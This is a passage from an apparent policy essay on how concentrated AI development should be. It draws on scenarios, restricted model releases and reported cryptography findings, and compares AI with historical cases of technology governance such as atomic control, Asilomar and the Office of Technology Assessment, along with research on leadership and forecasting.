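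They think the design of a project matters more than the number of projects. Two possible designs put one dangerous step under central control and leave the rest to competitors. In the first, a central project would do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models close to its best with private companies that compete to sell them. In the second, several companies would stay independent but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

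*The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2026) makes a more confident argument against merging to beat China. It argues that America can win at the frontier but not at centralisation, because an authoritarian state is already built to centralise and faces no political consequences at home for doing so. This is a good argument against copying China's whole system, but it has less force against a limited project watched by courts and legislators.

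A project run jointly by several governments might seem safer than an American one. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores that option, though most of it is unfinished and the group doesn't plan to continue it. Forethought's related note *AGI and World Government* points out that if progress were explosive enough, the first project to build AGI could gradually become a world government without anyone choosing this. In that case, sharing control among countries from the start would matter a great deal.

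All of these compromises must also be politically viable. In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Anton Leicht warns that current incentives push towards systems that are incompatible with decentralisation. A compromise may have many thoughtful supporters but no industry or ministry that gains much from it.

### Slow and fast, central and dispersed

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, treats the speed of progress and the concentration of development as separate variables. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, vary in whether AI research speeds itself up or levels off, and in whether one actor dominates or several compete.

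In *Plateau*, progress slows and small open models spread to phones and laptops. One ending is happy, because people have time to adapt and large organisations strengthen their defences. In the other, called "Decentralised mayhem", an unexpected breakthrough speeds progress up again. A company publishes the weights of a powerful model with safeguards against misuse, which outsiders break within months. Hackers use the model to attack shops and local governments, and nobody can withdraw it.

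This second ending becomes less decentralised as America, the European Union and China ban the publication of models above a certain size, and small businesses have to buy protection from the companies that sell closed models. In another scenario, *Big AI*, deepfake crises lead America to restrict open models, and a few firms take over the market. In one of its endings, even governments can't challenge those firms.

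Scenarios make it easier to see how the spread of AI could lead to centralised power. If AI spreads before defences are ready, the resulting attacks can frighten voters into accepting far more central control than they would have chosen earlier. Anyone who wants AI to stay dispersed therefore has a strong reason to take misuse seriously. Scenarios aren't evidence of what will happen, though, and *Plateau* has already been wrong in assuming that progress would stall by late 2026.

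### Restricted release

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. The model found a flaw that had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to a group of large organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

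This arrangement made many people safer even though they never used the model, because a repair to a phone or web browser protects everyone who installs it. Organisations outside the group gained less, especially those that rely on specialised or outdated software that none of the chosen companies maintains. The power went mainly to Anthropic, which decided whom to protect first. Its partners also got early access to a technology that their smaller competitors couldn't use, and several of them, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have invested in Anthropic.

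Bostrom's argument supports the restriction, since one published copy could have armed thousands of attackers. Buterin's argument supports using the model for repairs but counts against letting a single company choose the defenders. It also makes practical sense to restrict access first, because a company can widen it later but can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

The benefit of restricting access lasts only until others catch up. Given how far open models lag in cybersecurity, a restriction might give defenders about half a year, which is long enough to fix a web browser but perhaps not the control system of a power station. An independent body could choose the recipients by published rules and set a date for reviewing the restriction. This would preserve most of the public safety benefit while reducing Anthropic's power.

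The *Bulletin* points out that a system this powerful can't be open to everyone, usable anonymously and safe for everyone at once. Checking who customers are would sacrifice some anonymity but let many more defenders use such a model. It would also create a list of users that a government might demand to see.

### The code-breaking discoveries

A harder case came from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published several results from an internal model, including a new method of attack. Eli Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, explains that the attack targets a new generation of mathematical puzzles designed to withstand quantum computers, not the ones that protect banking today. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack didn't break the new American standards.

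The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, then issued a separate warning. OpenAI and Anthropic had privately told the government about unpublished weaknesses in cryptography already in use, and officials urged organisations to replace it sooner. *The New York Times* reported that the agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinated with the NSA. Jim VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, called the effort in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime".

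According to Maura Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause. In their joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they didn't announce a pause.

Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. Her reasons are that cryptographers find out whether a code is safe by attacking it, and that nobody can assume a discovery will stay in one country or a few companies. Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer, but she also has a commercial interest in the field as a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells products based on encryption.

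The public warning made people safer, because organisations can start replacing weak encryption without knowing exactly how to break it. Keeping the details secret also protects them while they do so. But the secrecy gives the NSA power, because it spies on foreign communications and could use the weaknesses itself, and foreigners have no way to check whether it does. The companies gained power too, since they now know things about the world's security that most governments don't.

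Buterin warns that the centre can itself become the source of danger, and the NSA's record gives some reason for concern. The agency had good reasons to keep a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for its own use, and did so until somebody stole the tool that exploited it. The tool appeared online in 2017, and attackers then used it in WannaCry, a worldwide attack that disrupted British hospitals.

Goldwasser's position, that publication of an attack should be delayed, seems better than a pause in research. A delay gives people time to protect themselves, whereas a pause leaves the same weakness for somebody else to find. But her position is harder to apply to encryption than to ordinary software. A company can often repair a program in weeks, but replacing the encryption in banks, cars and satellites takes years. During those years a small group has to keep the attack secret, and other people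 have to trust that group.

### What industry leaders want

The heads of AI companies disagree about concentration in ways that often suit their businesses.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency to license the most powerful models. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that superintelligence should be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated with any person, company or country. OpenAI makes its money by selling access to models it controls, so it could make superintelligence cheap and widely available while control stayed concentrated. Licensing would probably burden a new competitor more than it would burden OpenAI.

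Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead in AI, partly by limiting their adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would then share the benefits with countries that joined it. This plan would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei also listed AI companies among those that might seize power. This warning deserves extra weight because it invites closer regulation of his own company.

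Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that if regulation killed open-source AI, a few companies in America and China would control what everyone reads and sees online. Meta was giving its models away at the time, which cost it less than it would have cost OpenAI because Meta earned its money from advertising. LeCun has since left to start his own AI company.

Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, told Congress in 2023 that open models spread AI's economic gains by letting small companies build their own products. His site attracts more users when there are more open models.

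These interests don't show that any of the four is wrong, nor do they fully explain the disagreement. LeCun has long argued that language models are far less capable than Amodei believes, and that fears of catastrophe are premature. In the calculation with five hundred actors, he would put each actor's chance of causing a disaster far below 1%. At one in a million, the total risk would be only 0.05%, and there would be little reason to give anyone central control.

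## How well did institutions steer earlier technologies?

Governments have often had to decide what to do about a new technology while the people who understood it best disagreed or had money at stake. British politicians faced this problem when machines took over weaving, as did American officials with the atomic bomb and genetic engineering. The US Congress set up an office to help with such decisions in 1972 and closed it in 1995.

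### Weavers and power looms

In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton. By about 1795, British factories could do it in 300. The new machines put many home spinners out of work, but people still had to weave all the cheap yarn by hand. By some accounts, handloom weavers in the 1780s and 1790s earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

Handloom weavers prospered at first, but a weaver's weekly earnings fell from 20 shillings in 1806 to just over 8 in 1820, while factories were installing power looms (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*).

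The economist David Ricardo watched this happen from Parliament. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, a reasonable conclusion to draw from spinning. But he also sat on a committee on poor relief, which heard that many workers couldn't earn a living. In 1821 he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' troubles were probably the reason.

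They explain how a productive machine can hurt workers. An employer decides whether to hire another person by what that person would add, not by what the average worker produces. Suppose ten weavers make 100 pieces of cloth a week, and a mill then makes 120 with two people minding machines. Output per worker has risen from 10 pieces to 60, but a third minder might add almost nothing, so the owner would have no reason to raise wages to attract one. Workers gain if the industry grows enough to need them for other tasks, as it did after spinning machines were introduced, or if new kinds of work appear.

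Parliament knew about the weavers, who petitioned it repeatedly. In 1835 a select committee compared how much food their weekly earnings had bought over the years. Averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, the amount had fallen from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds by the early 1820s. But fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. For much of this period, the law also stopped workers from bargaining together, while factory owners could agree not to hire people who had left another mill. When about 60,000 people gathered in Manchester in 1819 to demand political reform, the authorities broke up the meeting by force.

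Acemoglu and Johnson argue that most workers gained from industrialisation only after about 1850. By then railways and heavy industry were creating new jobs, and workers were gaining votes and stronger unions. On their account, better technology wasn't enough to benefit most workers without a change in who held power.

Economic historians disagree about how bad the earlier decades were. Estimates of the rise in real wages across the whole economy between 1770 and 1833 range from 8% to 40%, depending on which wage and price records a historian trusts. Gregory Clark's records give the highest figure, which is still only about half a percent a year, and show little growth until well into the 1810s. Joel Mokyr points to other causes of hardship, including the Napoleonic Wars, bad harvests and a fast-growing population.

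Power looms can't fully explain the weavers' losses either. Rates for weaving muslin in Bolton started falling soon after 1800, when there were hardly any power looms. Even in 1813, Britain had only 2,400 power looms, compared with 212,000 handloom weavers. Newcomers had crowded into weaving because it was easy to learn and needed little equipment, and their numbers probably pushed rates down before the machines did.

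The timing also counts against Acemoglu and Johnson's argument. Historians broadly agree that real wages grew steadily from the mid or late 1830s, but most working men in the towns couldn't vote until 1867, and unions didn't have secure legal status until the 1870s. Parliament restricted children's factory work in 1833, when hardly any workers had the vote. So political power can't have been necessary for every gain, and new kinds of work probably did more to start wages rising. The argument still holds in a narrower form. The weavers had no votes and no legal unions, and Parliament did almost nothing for them in the decades when they most needed help, although it had the evidence.

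### Controlling the atom

In January 1946, American military planners assumed they had 196 atomic bombs when they had about seven. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how secrecy kept even senior government officials from knowing basic facts about the weapon they were making policy for.

That month the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study how to control atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, and the other three were senior figures at a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. Oppenheimer taught his colleagues the physics. The group visited the secret plants, questioned scientists and engineers, and worked on almost nothing else for seven weeks.

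Barnard, Oppenheimer and their three colleagues began with very different views and expected only to list some options. They ended up agreeing on a plan, which they set out in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

Most people at the time wanted countries to promise not to build bombs and to let inspectors check. The consultants began with this idea and gave it up, for reasons that still matter to anyone designing an inspection system:

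- A country making reactor fuel and a country making a bomb do much of the same work, so inspectors would have to judge its intentions.
- A single plant for enriching uranium might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. Few talented people would want such a job.
- Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind. They couldn't search for a factory whose working principle they had never heard of.

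The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, run the dangerous plants and do its own research. Countries could still use small reactors and radioactive materials for medicine and science. Inspection would be much simpler, because anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever their stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that none would gain a great advantage by seizing the ones on its soil.

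The plan had a technical weakness. Oppenheimer had suggested "denaturing" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, to make the fuel hard to use in a bomb. The consultants admitted that a skilled country might reverse this, but they still relied on it to decide which reactors were safe. Other scientists objected soon after publication, and the idea didn't work out. Most of the group had learned the subject from Oppenheimer only weeks before, so they would have struggled to notice his mistake.

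President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, to present an American plan to the United Nations. Baruch didn't want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto, and left more of the mining to private companies. He also wanted to survey Soviet uranium at the start and let America keep its bombs until later.

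Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Countries would destroy all their atomic bombs within three months of a treaty, and the veto would stay. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Baruch's plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

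Baruch made the American plan for international control of atomic energy easier for the Soviet Union to refuse. He insisted that no country be able to veto punishment for violations, though critics pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could act against it with or without a vote. Time magazine noted that a country willing to commit a major violation would probably refuse its punishment too.

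But a better negotiator would probably have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes how Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the American government had also lost hope and was negotiating mainly for propaganda. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning several causes were each enough to produce it.

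The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The consultants had correctly warned that America's monopoly wouldn't last, and their understanding of inspection was far ahead of the public debate, but their expertise gave Stalin and Truman no reason to trust each other.

### Scientists pause their own research

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. Some worried they might accidentally make a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics.

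In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* explains that one kind gave bacteria a resistance they didn't already have, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Berg's group also called for a meeting, held at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The scientists there agreed to resume most work with safeguards that matched the risk of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

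The people who understood the technology raised the alarm, assessed the danger and wrote most of the rules. They acted quickly and were well informed, but they were also judging their own work. The guidelines bound only laboratories that took federal money, and private companies could choose whether to follow them. The pause had no effect on the Soviet Union, which was setting up a huge secret biological weapons programme in the same years.

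**The dispute in Cambridge.** Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for moderately risky experiments, classed as P3 on a scale up to P4. It announced a public meeting in a local newspaper's classified advertisements, without mentioning recombinant DNA, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground*. Hardly anyone came, but some of Harvard's own biologists thought the laboratory was unsafe, and the argument soon reached the city council.

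Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted to ban the research. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* records that at the first hearing he told Harvard's scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople. In July 1976 the council voted five to four to ask for a three-month pause in P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported, and to set up a review board.

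James Sullivan, Cambridge's city manager, explained in a letter that August how he had chosen the board's members. He rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of biologists, because biologists were the ones disagreeing and few had open minds. He picked residents instead, including a structural engineer, a nurse, a businessman who had once been mayor, and a doctor specialising in infectious diseases. The board could hire consultants and ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for documents.

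The board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. In January 1977 it decided unanimously that the work could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. The added requirements included a place for laboratory technicians on the universities' safety committees and specific safety training for staff, according to the National Library of Medicine. Mayor Vellucci's proposal for a total ban failed in February, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, and Vellucci then voted for the board's rules along with the rest of the council.

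The board's verdict was close to what the scientists had wanted, but the seven months of delay brought some protection for technicians, who faced the greatest risk and had had little say. The delay also led to a decision that the losing side accepted. Cambridge Day credits the debate with leading to the city's later boom in biotechnology. Clear local rules may have reassured companies, but having Harvard and MIT nearby must have mattered much more.

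### An office to advise Congress

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was meant to give Congress its own source of technical advice, so that members didn't have to rely on the president's officials or on lobbyists. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the two parties, governed it. Congressional committees requested studies, and a staff of roughly 140 carried them out with help from outside contractors.

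For each study, the US Office of Technology Assessment gathered an advisory panel that included companies, academics and campaigners with opposing interests. Panel members criticised drafts but didn't have to agree with one another or approve the final report. The staff then published a report that set out several policy options and their likely effects, usually without recommending one. This let both political parties use the same report and left the choice to politicians.

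The OTA's work on lie detectors shows what this could achieve. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraph tests more widely on government employees to find out who was leaking secrets. A House committee asked the OTA whether the tests worked. The OTA found some evidence that polygraphs could help to investigate a specific crime, but very little research on whether they could screen large numbers of employees. Opponents of the tests cited the study for years, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using them to screen staff. The study wasn't the only cause, since trade unions had also campaigned for the ban, but it had made it much harder to defend the tests as scientific.

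Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and they wanted to start with Congress itself. Critics of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment said that its studies took too long, often well over a year, and that other agencies could do the work. Some conservatives also distrusted the office because its studies had cast doubt on Reagan's plan for missile defence. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, led an attempt to save it, but Congress withdrew the office's funding and it closed in September 1995.

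Saving money can't have been the main reason Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which cost about $22 million a year, around 1% of the budget for Congress and its agencies. The office was probably an easy target because few people outside Washington would miss it. Equal representation of the two parties protected its reports from obvious bias but gave neither party a strong reason to fight for it. Congress never repealed the law that created the office and could reopen it by funding it again.

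### Were some technologies just easier?

People remember these cases partly because of how they ended. Asilomar looks wise because no engineered microbe has escaped and caused an epidemic, but if the experiments were never very dangerous, we would have the same record without any rules. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines within three years, as scientists found the risks smaller than they had expected.

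A rough test from the cotton industry supports this objection. The same kind of Parliament, with the same narrow electorate, governed when machines took over spinning and when they took over weaving. Many displaced spinners found work as weavers, while most displaced weavers found no work as good as what they had lost. Since the institutions had barely changed, the difference came mainly from the technology and the other jobs available.

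The spinners therefore fared fairly well without good institutions, and in 1946 a well-informed process wasn't enough to prevent an arms race. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest a better use for such history. They look at how people formed beliefs and made decisions, because a single shock could have changed how any one case ended.

By this standard, the Cambridge board did well even if the research was harmless, because its members heard both sides and could have recommended a ban. The consultants of 1946 did well on inspection and badly on denaturing. Parliament served the weavers badly, and that would be true even if a lucky boom had rescued them.

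In 1925 the US Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol after several workers who made it died of poisoning. An expert committee then found no good reason to ban it but called for more research. The government left the industry to fund most of that research over the next forty years, and the scientist who led it kept assuring the government that the product was safe. America began phasing out leaded petrol only in the 1970s.

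### How AI compares

| | Who had to cooperate | Time available | Where expertise sat | Could people undo a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Power looms** | Parliament and many mill owners | Decades | Mills and workshops | Laws, yes; lost livelihoods, mostly no |
| **Atomic energy** | Two rival governments | About three years | Government laboratories | Hardly, once both had bombs |
| **Recombinant DNA** | Laboratories that mostly shared one funder | Two to three years | Universities | Rules, yes; an escaped microbe, no |
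| **Frontier AI** | A few companies, rival governments and users of open models | Months to a few years | Private companies | Rules, yes; published weights, no |

**Number of actors.** The NIH could influence nearly every American laboratory that did recombinant DNA research, because it funded them. AI companies don't need government grants, but they do need advanced chips. These come from very few suppliers, which makes them similar to the uranium that the 1946 consultants wanted to control. But each bomb needs its own uranium, whereas anyone who has a finished model can copy it almost for free. Control over chips can therefore limit who trains the largest models much better than it can limit who has them a year later.

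**Speed.** The NIH took 16 months after Asilomar to issue its guidelines, and a typical OTA study took about as long. Open-weight models now catch up with the best closed ones in less than a year, so a study that slow could produce advice about a model that anyone can already download. Careful advice needn't take this long. The Cambridge board's hundred hours of hearings and discussion would fit into three working weeks if somebody paid the members to attend full-time.

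AI differs most from the atomic case in who has the expertise. The American government owned the atomic laboratories and could give five consultants full access to them. Private companies now have most of the AI expertise and the strongest models, some of which they have never released. The consultants concluded that an inspector has to be as well informed as the operator. By that standard, a government that learns about a model mainly from its developer isn't equipped to inspect it. The history of leaded petrol shows how long relying on a producer for information can mislead people.

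Governments could hire their own experts and demand access, but they would have to compete with the companies for staff. They might also use AI to assess AI, which raises a new problem because the technology being regulated would be doing some of the regulators' work. No earlier technology could do this; a power loom, for example, couldn't draft a factory inspector's report. Lovén argues that AI now competes with courts, licensing bodies and legislatures for their role.

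AI is also harder to check from outside than a bomb programme. Zaidi and Dafoe note that other countries can detect a nuclear test, and that extra bombs add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back. They see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful to a military rival, so the pressure to keep improving it may last longer.

**Reversibility.** The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that safety would depend on "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" (quoted in Nielsen 2024, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*). This advice is easier to follow when people can correct their mistakes. Cambridge could lift its pause and the NIH could relax rules that proved too strict, but a company that publishes a dangerous model can't take it back.

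That is the argument for restricting a new model at first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Cambridge is also an example of how to end a restriction. The council paused the experiments while a board of residents reviewed them, and let the work go ahead soon after the board reported.

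## What makes leaders wise, and can a society produce more of them?

Von Neumann thought safety would depend on many small, correct decisions. Nielsen quotes him as saying that people would need patience, flexibility and intelligence to make them. Intelligence is the easiest of the three to test, but psychologists who study wisdom think it isn't enough.

*Wise leadership* means people in authority making decisions that are well informed, open to correction and aimed at the common good. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) argues that people need wisdom for problems they can't solve by analysis. Some of these problems involve values with no common scale, such as privacy and safety. In others, nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the world changes so fast that past data mislead. Decisions about AI often have all three features.

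People deal with such problems partly through rules of thumb, such as "avoid the worst case" or "trust your own judgement". These rules often conflict, so a wise person also has to choose between them, look for missing facts and notice when a rule has stopped working. Johnson and colleagues imagine a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. She shows wisdom, as distinct from expertise in hearts, by recognising what she doesn't know about this patient.

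### Measuring wise reasoning

Psychologists have several competing theories of wisdom. Grossmann (2024), in *Wisdom*, says they still disagree about basic matters such as whether empathy is part of it. Igor Grossmann and his colleagues mostly study *wise reasoning*, a narrower idea that is easier to measure. In one common test, people recall a recent conflict with a friend or colleague and then rate 21 statements about how they thought about it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). *Southerners Are Wiser Than Northerners Regarding Interpersonal Conflicts in China* lists the five habits that the test covers:

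- considering other people's perspectives
- expecting change, and seeing several ways a situation could unfold
- intellectual humility, such as double-checking whether one's own opinion might be wrong
- looking for a compromise
- viewing the event as an outsider would.

Scores on wisdom tests have only a weak positive correlation with intelligence, according to *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership, Sustainability, Inequality* (Grossmann and Brienza, 2018). Intelligence may just make someone who wants to win an argument better at finding evidence for their own side. Good intentions aren't enough either, because someone can want to help the public and never ask how their plan might fail.

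The test has two weaknesses that matter for choosing leaders. People may describe themselves as more open-minded than they were, and an ambitious politician would have a strong incentive to do so. The test also measures how people reason but not what they are trying to achieve, so a skilled fraudster could score well by paying close attention to other people's perspectives.

Wise reasoning also varies a lot within the same person. When people reported on their hardest problems over nine days, each person's wise-reasoning scores varied from day to day at least as much as average scores varied between people. Grossmann and Brienza give the example of King Solomon, who was famous for his wisdom but foolish in his personal life. In *Wisdom is a social-ecological rather than person-centric phenomenon*, Grossmann, Dorfman and Oakes conclude that researchers should study people's surroundings as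 well as their characters.

Small changes in a person's situation can help. In one experiment, Americans with strong political views thought about the possible election of a president they opposed. Half imagined it as an American living in the United States, and half as an Icelander living in Iceland. The second group showed more humility and were more willing to discuss politics with people from the other side. Grossmann and Brienza describe the effect of this kind of distance as reliable but not large.

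Their evidence about leaders is much thinner. They praise Anne Mulcahy, who rescued Xerox after listening to its critics and apologising for past mistakes, and contrast her with executives whose companies had scandals. But they already knew who had succeeded, so to show that wise reasoning makes better leaders, somebody would have to measure leaders' reasoning before they took office.

### Do individual leaders matter?

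Choosing wise leaders matters only if leaders affect what happens. This is hard to establish because a booming economy helps a leader stay in office, so a leader's long tenure may be the result of good times rather than the cause.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office. They collected data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of the 105 who died in office, they excluded those who were assassinated, since an assassination may be a response to economic trouble. That left 57 deaths from illness or accident with enough data to use. They compared average economic growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after, and asked whether growth changed more than it normally does in that country.

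It did. The variance of these changes (a measure of how widely they were spread) was 1.312 times what chance alone would produce. We can turn this into an estimate of how much leaders matter:

effect = normal variation in growth × √((1.312 − 1) ÷ years averaged)

Annual growth in these countries typically varied by about 6 percentage points, and each average covered five years, so the effect is 6 × √(0.312 ÷ 5), or about 1.5 percentage points a year. This is the difference in growth between an average leader and one who is one standard deviation better, which means better than about five in six leaders. Over a decade, it would make a country about 16% richer.

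When a leader died, growth was as likely to fall as to rise, since some countries lost a good leader and others a bad one. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% a year after he died.

The effect came from autocracies, where it was about 2.1 points. Jones and Olken could detect none in democracies. The effect was larger for autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature. This suggests that leaders matter most when nobody can stop them, which makes the AI-enabled coups and one-man control discussed earlier more worrying.

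Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, point out that a change of leader can be disruptive in itself, so an effect found by this method could reflect the disruption rather than a difference in quality. Jones and Olken partly addressed this by leaving out the first year or two after each death, and their results generally held up.

Berry and Fowler also tested this by shuffling the order in which each country's leaders served and checking whether growth matched the real terms of office better than the shuffled ones. They too found that national leaders affect growth, especially in autocracies. American state governors affected crime and public spending but not overall prosperity. The tests showed clear effects for sports coaches but little evidence that chief executives affected their companies' performance.

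Researchers still dispute whether leaders matter more in autocracies than in democracies. According to Berry and Fowler, *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) found that leaders' effects were at least as large in democracies. It also found that few individual leaders had a statistically significant effect on growth. Leaders may therefore matter a great deal as a group even though we can rarely tell, even afterwards, which ones were good.

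**Education.** In *Do Educated Leaders Matter?*, Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2011) used the same approach to study whether educated leaders do better. From data on more than 1,000 leaders between 1875 and 2004, they examined those who left office through natural death or terminal illness. Growth fell by 0.713 percentage points after the departure of a leader with a postgraduate degree, but by only 0.05 points after the death of a leader without one, according to a passage from the paper quoted in the blog post *Do educated leaders matter?* (2011).

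Leaders' education isn't random, even if their illnesses are. Those with doctorates may come from richer families or govern countries with better civil services, and the degree might get credit for the effects of these advantages. *What Good Is a College Degree?* (2016), by Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu, challenged the finding. Among national leaders, American politicians who had narrowly won their elections, and Brazilian mayors whom auditors had inspected at random, those with degrees generally did no better than those without. This evidence is stronger because it covers several kinds of office and outcome, so a degree is probably a poor test of who will govern well.

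All of these studies also rely on things that are easy to count, such as economic growth, which is a doubtful measure of wisdom. A leader who let companies take reckless risks with AI could raise growth for years before anything went wrong.

### Who stands for office?

*Bad Politicians* (Caselli and Morelli, 2004) explains why politics can attract less able and less honest people. Suppose a seat in parliament pays $100,000 a year. A talented engineer who earns $180,000 would lose $80,000 by taking it, while someone who earns $60,000 would gain $40,000. A dishonest candidate can also expect bribes, so the job is worth more to him than to an honest one. The engineer would benefit from better government whoever provides it, so she might reasonably hope that another able person will stand instead. If bad politicians then make office less respected, even fewer good candidates will stand.

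Sweden seems to have avoided this. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) studied everyone who had served as a local councillor or member of parliament there over nearly three decades. Nearly all Swedish men of that generation had taken army reasoning tests at about 18, and a psychologist had interviewed them to judge their leadership potential, so the researchers could compare politicians with the rest of the population on results from long before they entered politics. For women, who hadn't taken the tests, they used a measure based on earnings.

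Swedish politicians scored well above average on both reasoning and leadership, and members of parliament scored higher than councillors. The politicians also scored higher than their own brothers, so their advantage didn't come only from having successful parents. Their parents' incomes and occupations closely matched those of the whole population, so Swedish voters could elect able politicians who were also representative in family background.

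Other countries may not get the same result. Most Swedish councillors serve part-time and keep their ordinary jobs, so the engineer would give up much less. Swedish parties also choose who appears on their lists, and they may be good at spotting talent. The tests measured ability, not honesty or wise reasoning.

There is some evidence that changing the rules can change who stands for office. In Italy, mayors' pay jumps when a town's population passes certain thresholds. Stefano Gagliarducci and Tommaso Nannicini (2013) compared towns just above and just below one threshold, and found that higher pay attracted more educated candidates and that the better-paid mayors ran their administrations more efficiently.

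In 1993 Sweden's Social Democrats began alternating men and women on their candidate lists. *Gender Quotas and the Crisis of the Mediocre Man* (Besley, Folke and colleagues, 2017) found that where this raised women's share of seats by 10 percentage points, the share of competent men rose by about 3 points. Mediocre male leaders had tended to surround themselves with other mediocre men, and the rule made this harder.

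In *Do democracies select more educated leaders?*, Besley and Reynal-Querol studied more than 1,400 national leaders between 1848 and 2004 and found that democracies were about 20% more likely than autocracies to select highly educated ones. Elections therefore don't systematically favour the ignorant, but the more educated leaders weren't necessarily wiser.

### Can people learn better judgement?

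Even an able leader has to judge what will happen next. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in his early work that famous experts were especially poor forecasters. He later helped run the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency held from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a ceasefire or a change of government.

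The organisers scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. An 80% forecast would score (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, if the event occurred and 0.64 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise a score the most.

The project randomly assigned some volunteers to training and some to teams:

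- **Training** took about an hour. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for common biases. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, found that it improved scores by 6 to 11% in each of the four years.
- **Teams** shared information and challenged one another's reasoning. Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that after the first year, people in teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone.
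- **Feedback** came from regular scores and rankings. Everyone received these, so the experiment couldn't show how much they added. People who forecast more often did tend to be more accurate.

The project also put the best 2% of forecasters in elite teams, which did better still. So selection worked in addition to training, probably because the scores gave the organisers an objective way to choose people. Grossmann and Brienza note that people who appreciate diverse viewpoints tend to forecast world events more accurately, which is some evidence that wise reasoning helps outside personal disputes.

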